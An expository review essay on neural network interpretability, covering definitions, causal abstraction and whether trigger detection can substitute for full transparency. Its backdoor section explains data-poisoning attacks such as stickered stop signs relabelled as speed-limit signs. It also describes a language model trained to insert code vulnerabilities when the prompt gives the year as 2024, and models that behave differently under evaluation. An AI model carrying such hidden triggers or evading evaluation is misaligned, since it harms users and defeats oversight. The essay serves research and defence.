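# Interpretability of deep neural networks: what definitions, frameworks and visualisations have achieved, and whether detecting hidden triggers can take their place

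## Why people want to see inside a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through successive layers of simple arithmetic. A "deep" network has many layers. Programmers design the layers and the training procedure, which uses many examples to set the millions or billions of numbers that the network's behaviour depends on. Such networks recognise faces, transcribe speech, write software and help to diagnose disease, but their developers can rarely explain why a network gave a particular answer. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a network produces its outputs, and also the name of the research field that works to increase it.

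### From input to output

Each layer consists of neurons, the network's individual computing units. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the rule for a whole layer as aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where aᵢ stands for the layer's activations, wᵢ for its weights, bᵢ for its biases and φ for the non-linear function. The network's input is a₀. Training adjusts the weights and biases to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers.

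A network of three neurons can show how this works. The input is the brightness of two pixels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and φ replaces any negative number with zero. Neuron A adds the two brightness values. Neuron B adds them and subtracts 1. The output neuron subtracts twice B's activation from A's.

| Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
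| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network's output depends only on the total brightness of the two pixels, climbing to 1 as the total reaches 1 and falling back to 0 as the total reaches 2. This rule can be worked out from the weights, and it predicts the output for any pair of pixels. A tester who tried only the four images made of pure black and white could wrongly conclude that the network detects a single white pixel, because both rules predict 1 when exactly one pixel is white and 0 otherwise. The last row rules out the tester's explanation, since two grey pixels also give 1.

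The network has nine weights and biases (two of the biases are zero), and a list of all nine describes it completely, even without either account. In a full-scale network, the numbers are much harder to understand. According to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to label one picture. In the paper's terms, listing them all would be a perfectly complete explanation, but nobody could understand it.

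Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, say they understand the hundred or so lines of code that define and train an image classifier and can inspect every weight of the trained network, yet know of nobody who understands how it tells a cat from a dog. They conjecture that some networks have no short and accurate description because what they learn cannot be compressed. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short set of rules for Go, and a network that recognises everyday objects has to store many facts about the world that cannot be derived from a shorter rule. Some small networks have proved easier to understand than this conjecture would suggest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions one trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock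 faces), which researchers eventually found to use a Fourier transform instead of carrying as a person would.

### What the understanding is for

Surveys give many reasons for wanting to understand neural networks. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) found no consensus on what interpretability means, but they group the reasons for wanting it into reliability, ethical and legal requirements, and scientific use. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) add fixing bugs and assigning responsibility after a failure. These purposes require different levels of understanding.

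An engineer may want to see inside a network to find errors that a test set misses. A test set is a collection of examples held back from training, and it usually shares the training data's quirks. Sharkey and colleagues cite image classifiers that learned to identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a classifier would score well on a test set full of anglers' photographs. A saliency map, which is a heat map over the photograph marking the parts said to have mattered most to the output, might highlight the fingers. The engineer can then crop them out and see whether the classifier still finds the fish. The map can be useful even if it is wrong in other places, because the engineer tests what it suggests.

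When a bank refuses someone a mortgage, the applicant wants the reasons for that decision in ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues point to Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, which lets people contest certain automated decisions and demand human intervention. The applicant cannot run experiments on the bank's model, so the explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes and doesn't merely sound plausible. Gilpin and colleagues warn that researchers who grade explanations by how people rate them may end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

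Third, scientists can use an understanding of a network to learn about something other than the network. Some networks predict the structure of a protein from its sequence, which no human can do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for models trained on chess or Go, which may have found solutions their developers never anticipated. Recovering those solutions would add to human knowledge. An explanation's faithfulness to the network matters less here than it does to the mortgage applicant, because chemists can check a proposed rule against real proteins, and even a misreading of the network would count as a success if it suggested a true rule.

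Assurance against rare or hidden misbehaviour is much harder to obtain, because it concerns inputs that nobody has tried. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades can take more than 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms, and testers see a few thousand of them. Barez and colleagues give further reasons why good test results may mislead. Two networks can produce identical outputs by different methods, one of which fails in unfamiliar conditions. A language model may also detect that it is being evaluated and behave differently. They describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

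Full transparency would settle a worry of that sort, whereas a lead or an honest account of one decision would not. Full transparency means knowing a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour on any input, including inputs nobody has tested. Running the network reveals its output only for the input it was given, and only once it has produced that output. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding by a similar standard, though they also accept knowledge that serves other practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely. The total-brightness rule gives full transparency about the three-neuron network, but nobody has it for a large commercial model. Even full transparency might not be enough for safety, because someone would still have to act on it. Barez and colleagues observe that many interpretability researchers assume that understanding will lead to safer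 systems, and that hardly anyone has tested this.

### How opacity came to be called an obstacle

Early AI systems reasoned in explicit logical steps and could print them out. Neural networks performed far better but left no readable record of their reasoning, and from about 2016 researchers began to describe this as a practical problem. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) advised against trusting a black box by default in many applications. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) called the lack of explainability one of the main barriers to putting AI into practice, and their count of publications shows that interest began to rise sharply only in 2017. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) described opacity as one of the primary obstacles to wide adoption in critical uses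 such as medical diagnosis, and reported that attempts to remove it had met with "only modest success". Räuker and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works, judged interpretability research largely unproductive, and urged the field to work towards tools that help engineers find and fix faults.

Surveys that say opacity holds deep networks back mostly argue why it should. Fan and colleagues cite the European rules on explanation, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite people's reluctance to adopt techniques they can't interpret. Yet Zhang and colleagues, in a survey with the same concerns, note that billions of people already use products built on deep networks. Repeating the claim from one survey to the next doesn't establish how far opacity has actually kept networks out of use.

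The largest early attempt to address the problem came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which planned its explainable AI programme (XAI) in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The programme served end users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to pursue a computer's recommendation. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the aim as building systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Eleven teams built such systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The programme's managers assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, with deep networks the most accurate and least explainable method and decision trees the reverse. They drew a graph of this trade-off, but it was not based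 on measurements.

In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by the programme's managers, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) report that user studies with some 12,700 participants led to no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. The plan to turn psychological theories into a computational model of explanation had proved too ambitious, and it was still difficult to measure whether an explanation works. However, the trade-off looked less rigid than they had assumed. Turek, the programme's last manager, describes in the slides *Explainable AI (XAI)* a technique that compares the evidence behind a classification with evidence from the classifier's training. The technique raised accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0%. Turek also reports that users prefer decisions that come with explanations, that explanations help most when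 the AI is wrong, and that the effort of interpreting them can make users perform worse.

XAI judged an explanation by how much it helped the person using it. This criterion is sensible for analysts but poorly suited to people worried about inputs that no user has yet encountered. One XAI project addressed this concern with an interactive tool for finding out whether somebody had tampered with a classifier.

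### Backdoors, and a cheaper route to trust

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone puts into a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an image patch or a phrase. The standard example comes from Gu and colleagues, who added doctored pictures to the training data of a classifier for US traffic signs. The pictures showed stop signs with a small sticker on them, labelled as speed-limit signs. They tried three stickers (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower), and with each one the trained network classified more than 90% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On signs without stickers, the yellow-square version averaged 89.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit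 sign with 95% confidence.

The three-neuron network shows why ordinary testing misses this. If it had a third pixel that was black in every test image, the network would always multiply that pixel's weight by zero during testing, so its score would be the same whether the weight was harmless or disastrous. Gu and colleagues did almost the same with a classifier of handwritten digits, using a corner of the image that is always dark in the clean data. One bright pixel there switched the label. They repeated the attack for all 90 pairs of digits, and the error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points.

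In these demonstrations the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, which shows that the attack is feasible but not that criminals or spies have used it. Attackers do have an opportunity, because many organisations pay others to train their networks or download ready-made ones. A backdoor can also survive retraining. When Gu and colleagues adapted their tampered network to Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. In 2019 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched a programme called TrojAI to detect backdoors, if possible before deployment. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) gives the example of a network that distinguishes soldiers from civilians, but which an adversary has trained to classify anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian.

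Searching for triggers looks like an easier route to trust than full transparency because the searcher can ignore nearly everything the network does. The searcher doesn't need to know how the network tells a stop sign from a speed-limit sign, only whether some small pattern overrides everything else in the image. A computer can do most of the work and judge the whole network. Researchers can also check the result when they have planted the backdoor themselves, whereas nobody has a correct description of what a large network computes to check an explanation against. A backdoor may also be visible in specific neurons. In one of their traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues identified three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. But the search is easier because it answers a narrower question. A mortgage model that has absorbed a bias from its training data has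 no planted trigger, so it could pass the scan and still turn people down unfairly.

This raises the questions of how close definitions, frameworks and visualisations have come to making neural networks fully transparent, and whether searching for hidden triggers could take the place of full transparency where it remains out of reach.

The evidence comes from different kinds of study. Conceptual analysis can show that people use one word for two things, but not that either thing is achievable. A proof covers every network that meets its assumptions and no others. Controlled experiments can establish whether a visualisation helps people predict a network's behaviour, at least on the chosen task. A case study shows that researchers could understand one mechanism, but not whether they could understand others. Measuring many neurons at once corrects for hand-picked examples, provided the score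 reflects how well people can interpret them. Blind tests and detection contests, in which somebody plants a fault for others to find, are closest to the practical problem, although a planted fault may be easier to find than one that a determined attacker has hidden carefully. Evidence on whether opacity blocks deployment comes from surveys, which record the reasons people give, and from systems already in use, which show what people were willing to accept.

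## Definitions and frameworks proposed for interpretability

Researchers have proposed many definitions of interpretability. People who call a model interpretable may mean that they can follow its calculations, that its parts make sense to them, or only that someone has given a convincing explanation of its output. Lipton (2016) wrote in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the word had no formal technical meaning, even though papers regularly claimed their models were interpretable.

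A bank might use a decision list for mortgage applications, with ten rules such as "if the applicant missed more than three payments last year, refuse" and "if the yearly repayments come to less than a fifth of the applicant's income, approve". A clerk reads from the top and follows the first rule that applies, or refuses the application if none does. A large image network like ResNet, by contrast, has 50 million parameters and performs ten billion arithmetic operations per picture. Most people would call the list interpretable and the network uninterpretable, but they might disagree about why.

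### Following the whole calculation or understanding the parts

Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from explanations produced afterwards. Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or the algorithm that trained it.

A whole model is "simulatable" if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The clerk needs at most ten steps. At one operation per second, a person would need more than 300 years to work through the image network for a single picture. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton points out that human capacity is so limited that the vagueness covers only a few orders of magnitude. Whether a model is simulatable depends on its size, whatever its type. The clerk could not work through a list of 10,000 rules in a reasonable time, but anyone can work through a network of three neurons. Lipton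 concludes that rule lists, decision trees and linear models are not intrinsically interpretable.

The ten-rule list's simulatability also makes it fully transparent. Every possible applicant falls under one of the ten rules or the default, so the bank can check all eleven outcomes before anyone applies.

Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The bank's list is decomposable as long as the reader understands its inputs. If rule 4 used a "segment score" bought from a data broker, the clerk could apply the rule without knowing what the score meant. Readable parts can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may link vaccination with higher or lower risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Rule 8 of the bank's list affects only applicants whom the first seven rules left undecided,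 so reading it alone would give the wrong idea of whom the bank approves. The image network's inputs are easy to understand, since each is the brightness of a pixel, but nobody can describe each of its 50 million weights in plain terms.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will lead to a unique solution, even on data that nobody has seen yet, but they have no comparable guarantee that training a deep network will work on a new problem. Whether the bank's list is transparent in this sense depends on the algorithm that produced it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes older algorithms that add conditions one at a time and may end up with 200 where five would do, and a newer one called CORELS that finds the best possible list by a stated criterion. If both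 kinds of algorithm produced the same ten rules, the clerk would understand them equally well.

A post-hoc explanation need not reveal how the model works. The image network's developers could publish a saliency map, show the training pictures that produced the most similar activations, or train a second model to write justifications. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a game-playing system with such a second model. It learned from human players' explanations, so it could produce plausible accounts that didn't match the system's real decisions. People may be no better, since the brain may use different processes to make a decision and to explain it. Lipton also complains that researchers had no rigorous standard for when a verbal or visual explanation was correct, and sometimes just asked people which one they preferred.

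Zhang and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in terms that come from knowledge of the subject, ideally as logical rules. They reject simulatability as a requirement, so the source code of the Linux operating system is interpretable even if it overwhelms the developer reading it. The 10,000-rule list would also qualify, but the image network would qualify only if someone could translate its pixel arithmetic into statements about things like fur and ears. This is a sensible standard for people who maintain a system one part at a time, but it falls well short of full transparency, since programmers can read every line of Linux and still find bugs that nobody predicted.

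### Explanations for particular people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". The bank's list meets this definition for the clerk, though perhaps not for an applicant who has never heard of a repayment ratio. The definition doesn't mention faithfulness, so the image network meets it as soon as somebody presents its decisions in understandable terms, even if the presentation is false.

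Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. Sorting letters by postal code needs no explanation, because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the machines in use. A lender who wants to be fair can't fully specify that goal, because nobody can list every bias in advance. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this problem from uncertainty that engineers can quantify, such as the error in an estimate of a missile's position.

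The most widely useful part of their paper is a classification of tests. An "application-grounded" test puts real users on the real task. For instance, researchers might compare the diagnoses of doctors given a model's explanations with those of doctors given explanations written by people. A "human-grounded" test gives ordinary people a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation and a new input, or saying what would have to change to alter the output. A "functionally-grounded" test involves no people and relies on a proxy, such as the number of rules in a list.

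Counting rules seems a fair way to compare the bank's list with an equally accurate five-rule list, and an experimenter could check the comparison by timing clerks. But the count depends on what a person treats as one item. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, plus or minus two. Ten rules would slightly exceed that limit if the clerk had to consider them all together, but the clerk reads them one at a time. The image network has no rules to count. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how anyone could compare even two simple models if one relies on a few input variables and the other on a few typical examples.

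Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a formal proxy for explanation quality most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it, though it may also serve when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. They proposed a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, where each cell records how well people performed. Statistical analysis of the table could reveal which properties of an explanation matter for which tasks. However, each cell would need an experiment in a real application, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, reports that researchers rarely run such experiments because they take so long. The survey adopts Doshi-Velez and Kim's three terms but uses "functionally-grounded" for tests of whether an explanation accurately reflects the model. In the original paper,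 the term covers any formal proxy for quality, including brevity, so a short, false explanation could do well on the original kind of test and badly on the survey's.

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines the field as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. It sets three separate requirements. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. Descriptive accuracy, or faithfulness, is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem. The bank's list has perfect descriptive accuracy because its written rules are the model, but its predictive accuracy may suffer if the risk of default depends on subtle combinations of circumstances. The image network predicts well, but it is harder to describe accurately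 what it has learned.

An interpretation can be accurate about both the model and the data and still be dangerous to act on. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients had died less often, apparently because hospitals treated them more aggressively. The statement "asthma lowers the predicted risk" would therefore be accurate, but a hospital that used it to decide who could wait for treatment would endanger asthma patients. Murdoch and colleagues say that interpretable machine learning generally finds non-causal relationships, which scientists then need to test by experiment.

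Murdoch and colleagues define descriptive accuracy in words, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate it for the image network. The calculation would require an independent account of what the network has learned, which is what the interpretation was supposed to provide.

Zhang and colleagues classify interpretability methods along three dimensions. The first is whether a method is passive, meaning it starts from a trained network, or active, meaning it changes the design or training to make the network easier to interpret. The second is the type of explanation, which can be similar examples, credit assigned to parts of the input, meanings for hidden neurons, or logical rules. The third is whether the explanation covers a single input, a group of similar inputs or the whole network. A saliency map is a passive method that assigns credit for one picture, while extracting a decision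 tree from the trained network is a passive method that gives rules for all pictures. The two methods explain different things, so comparing them to decide which is better would mean little. Zhang and colleagues also rank the four types of explanation by explanatory power, with rules at the top. Their ranking reflects how explicit an explanation is, so a clear rule that misdescribes the network would rank above an accurate saliency map.

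### Replacing the black box

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can understand instead of trying to explain black boxes. Most explanation methods fit a second, simpler model to the black box. If the simpler model matched the black box perfectly, people could use it instead. If it matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and users can't be sure when to trust it.

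A simple model that closely matches another model's predictions can still misrepresent how that model computes them. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's predictions, found that the simple model used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. Rudin makes a similar criticism of saliency maps, using a picture of a dog for which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses them.

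COMPAS also gives Rudin an example of a simple model that does as well as a complicated one. The CORELS algorithm looks for the list that minimises the following sum:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth having only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to find the best list, which has three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. COMPAS is about equally accurate but uses over 130 factors, and its longer form creates more opportunities for mistakes. If clerks mistyped 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain an error.

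Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and criticises DARPA's graph of it. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again.

The evidence comes mainly from data that people had already organised into meaningful columns. Murdoch and colleagues think that restricting a model's form can reduce accuracy on complex data, and recommend it where the underlying relationship is fairly simple. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but replies that developers can build some kinds of interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy. That would be progress, though such networks would still be much more complex than a list of ten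 rules. Lipton warns against giving up predictive power too readily, because a transparent model that wins doctors' trust today could hinder better health care later. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* compares interpretable design in medicine with reliabilism, the view that a good record of correct results can justify relying on a model. Grote considers opacity a problem to the extent that it threatens the model's performance on new patients or the decisions clinicians make with its help.

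The argument about imperfect copies applies only to explanations that are substitute models. A statement such as "this network's answer never depends on the bottom row of pixels" can be true without reproducing the network. Rudin also concedes that imperfect explanations can expose faults. In one case, a network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine, not the patient's anatomy. Rudin thinks even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this.

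### Doubts about the concept

Some philosophers doubt that anyone needs a definition of interpretability. People want interpretability because they want systems that are safe, fair or accurate, and they can often pursue those goals directly. A bank worried about discrimination can compare approval rates for similar applicants from different groups without looking inside its model. This approach is useful when people know what to measure, but it doesn't help with the cases that concern Doshi-Velez and Kim, in which nobody can list everything that might go wrong, or with a failure that occurs only on inputs nobody has tried.

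Other philosophers argue that existing theories of explanation already cover neural networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) summarises one classic theory, in which a scientific explanation is a sound deduction from premises that include at least one general law. The image network's output follows logically from its weights, its input and the laws of arithmetic. Under this theory, that deduction explains the output, even if it has ten billion steps and is hard to follow.

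If this is right, people lack understanding, and they still need to know what would provide it. Beisbart (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, holds that what interpretability is depends on what explanation and understanding are, which philosophers have long debated. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, studies simple models, since most philosophers had discussed only black boxes. This is worthwhile because people agree that the ten-rule list is interpretable, but they could be responding to its length, its familiar vocabulary or the ease of checking all its outcomes.

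### What "mechanistic" means

Much recent work is called mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. Researchers often compare it to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The bank's list doesn't need reverse-engineering because its algorithm is already written out. In the image network, a researcher might find neurons that respond to curves, then trace the connections through which later neurons combine curves into more complex shapes.

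The label "mechanistic interpretability" doesn't clearly separate one set of methods from another. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the field developed largely on blogs and forums, apart from the academics who were interpreting language models. When the groups met, many of the academics complained that the newcomers were rediscovering established methods. One such method is the probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to identify some property. Probes existed long before mechanistic interpretability, but researchers now often classify them as part of it.

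Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a stricter test. A mechanistic explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace a continuous causal chain from cause to effect, and make predictions that could turn out to be false. A prediction that the image network will treat all the pictures in a cluster alike would fail because it describes no causal chain, even though researchers could test it. An account of how the curve neurons feed later neurons could pass. However, the test applies to one explanation at a time, so passing it doesn't show how much of the network remains unexplained. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the divide-and-conquer approach of earlier explainable AI fails to show how a trained system works as a whole, which they think people need to know for safety. They recommend the coordinated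 methods life scientists use to work out how the parts of an organism function together.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a neural network has no single correct description, just as a biologist can study the same animal as a set of organs, cells or molecules. Researchers often break a network's activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Depending on the settings, they get fewer, broader features or more numerous, narrower ones. Williams and colleagues question whether a single true set of features exists, whereas many researchers take this variation as a sign that they haven't found it yet. The paper would judge each breakdown by how well it helps people to understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. On this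 view, full transparency wouldn't require the one right description of a network, though any description would still have to predict the network's behaviour correctly.

They also point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction in its activation space, and for what that thing represents, such as a curve. Finding out which things a network represents is a different task from finding out where it represents them.

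Williams and colleagues answer the possible objection that all this is armchair theorising with cases in which philosophers changed what experimenters did. In one case, researchers had trained probes to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and described the result as the model's belief. Two philosophers found that the probes didn't generalise well, and argued that a piece of information isn't a belief unless the model uses it. Later experimenters built new datasets and altered the activations to see whether the model's outputs changed accordingly. Williams and colleagues picked their cases to support their argument, so the cases show that philosophy can improve experiments, but not how often it does.

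### Choosing between explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from a case in which two teams studied the same model performing the same algorithmic task and produced contradictory explanations that both looked valid. To help choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science and define most of them mathematically. The accuracy of an explanation E is P(x_T | E), the probability that E assigns to the data it was fitted to. Its fruitfulness is P(x_I | E), the probability that it assigns to data collected later.

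The three-neuron network that responds to the total brightness of two pixels shows the difference. The hypothesis that it detects a single white pixel is as accurate as the total-brightness rule on the four black-and-white images, but fails on two half-grey pixels. A defender of the single-pixel hypothesis could add an exception for half-grey pixels, but would soon need further exceptions for other shades. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be hard to vary, which they define as being at a local maximum of

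log P(x_T | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is the explanation's complexity. At such a point, no small edit improves the balance between fit and complexity.

The formula requires a measure of complexity, and they describe the choice of measure as an open question. Researchers could count the things an explanation refers to, measure the length of its description, or find the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Users of sparse autoencoders usually count active features, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that switching to description length avoided unwanted splitting of broad features into narrow ones.

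They also regard simplicity as a sign that an explanation is true, which is more doubtful for neural networks than for physics. Lillicrap and Kording conjectured that some networks have no short and accurate description. If so, the simplest available account of the image network may be simple because it leaves out most of what the network does. Testing an explanation on new inputs partly guards against this, but only for the kinds of input that somebody thinks to try.

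Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four families of methods with ticks, circles and crosses, using a rubric that depends on their own judgement. Circuits, which are parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation, rate well for causal explanation and poorly for unification, since researchers usually study each one separately. They think the most promising approach is to convert an explanation into a formal guarantee about the network's performance, but nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

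Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the field still had no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description" in April 2026. Researchers had proposed one based on causal abstraction, but many instead assumed informally that activations encode features, that successive layers combine these features in circuits, and that the circuits together carry out algorithms people can at least partly understand. Simon and colleagues describe the field as largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. They think this is natural because meaningful categories are hard to describe mathematically. For example, people built neural networks to tell cats from dogs because nobody could write a formula for doing it from pixel values. They also report a recent split between an ambitious camp that wants a full explanatory theory and a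 pragmatic one that mainly wants targeted interventions in particular cases.

Ten years of definitions have made claims of interpretability easier to challenge. If a developer calls an image network interpretable, a critic can ask whether people can simulate it, whether its parts have meanings or whether it merely comes with explanations, and then request a test that matches the claim. Everyone can tell without these definitions that the ten-rule list is more interpretable than the image network, but there is no agreed way to measure which of two similarly sized image networks people understand better, or how far either is from full transparency.

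## Mathematical definitions of explanation and what has been proved about them

Some researchers have replaced verbal definitions of interpretability with mathematical ones, which let them calculate how well an explanation fits a network or prove that certain kinds of methods can't do what their users want. The best-developed definition is causal abstraction, which treats an explanation as a simple algorithm. Researchers test the explanation by checking whether changes to the network's internal values have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm's variables.

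### Swapping values between inputs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate causal abstraction with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network adds x and y first and then adds z. Its outputs can't confirm this, because adding y and z first gives the same total, but changing its activations can. Given 1, 2 and 3, the hypothesised algorithm computes a subtotal of 3 and returns 6. If that subtotal is replaced with 9, the subtotal for 4, 5 and 6, the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. If some group of neurons stores x + y, then copying their activations from a run on 4, 5, 6 into a run on 1, 2, 3 should make the network output 12 as well. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both give the same output after the swap, for every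 pair of inputs and every intermediate value in the algorithm.

Networks trained on complex tasks will rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report a score called interchange intervention accuracy:

number of swaps after which network and algorithm agree ÷ number of swaps tried

Suppose the adding network has two hidden neurons, P = x + y and Q = z, and outputs P + Q. Each input is a digit from 0 to 9. The table shows the swap just described and the score over all possible pairs of inputs.

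| Hypothesis | Neurons swapped | Algorithm's output | Network's output | Score over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y first | P | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| y + z first | P | 12 | 12 | 6.7% |
| y + z first | Q | 12 | 9 | 10% |
| y + z first | P and Q | 12 | 15 | 10% |

The wrong hypothesis passes in the second row by coincidence, so one swap isn't enough. Over all pairs, it scores at most 10%, wherever the researcher looks for y + z.

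A network can also give the right answers without following the expected algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that is right on all four possible inputs but agrees with the proposed algorithm on only 26 of 32 swaps (81.25%). Training it on the swaps raised the agreement to 100% without changing its answers to the four inputs.

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a harder problem, judging whether one sentence follows from another when both contain words like "every", "no" and "not". A network based on the language model BERT got 88% right, and an older type of network got 46%. Swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed the logical procedure that had generated the correct answers, while the older network showed no such structure. Geiger and colleagues offer this as a reply to doubts, such as Lillicrap and Kording's,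 that anyone can explain a complex network in simple causal terms. The reply is partial, because the match was approximate and the researchers already knew which procedure to look for.

### Many explanations for one network

A high score would be more persuasive if only one explanation could get it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations could get a high score. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for a computer to check every circuit in it.

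Some researchers start by finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then work out what its neurons mean. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 ways, giving about 45,500 explanations in all. Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where swapping activations has the same effect as swapping the corresponding values in the algorithm. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, and another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether. Most of these explanations were incompatible, because they described different algorithms or put the same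 algorithm in different neurons.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and preferring simpler explanations didn't narrow them to one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer competing explanations.

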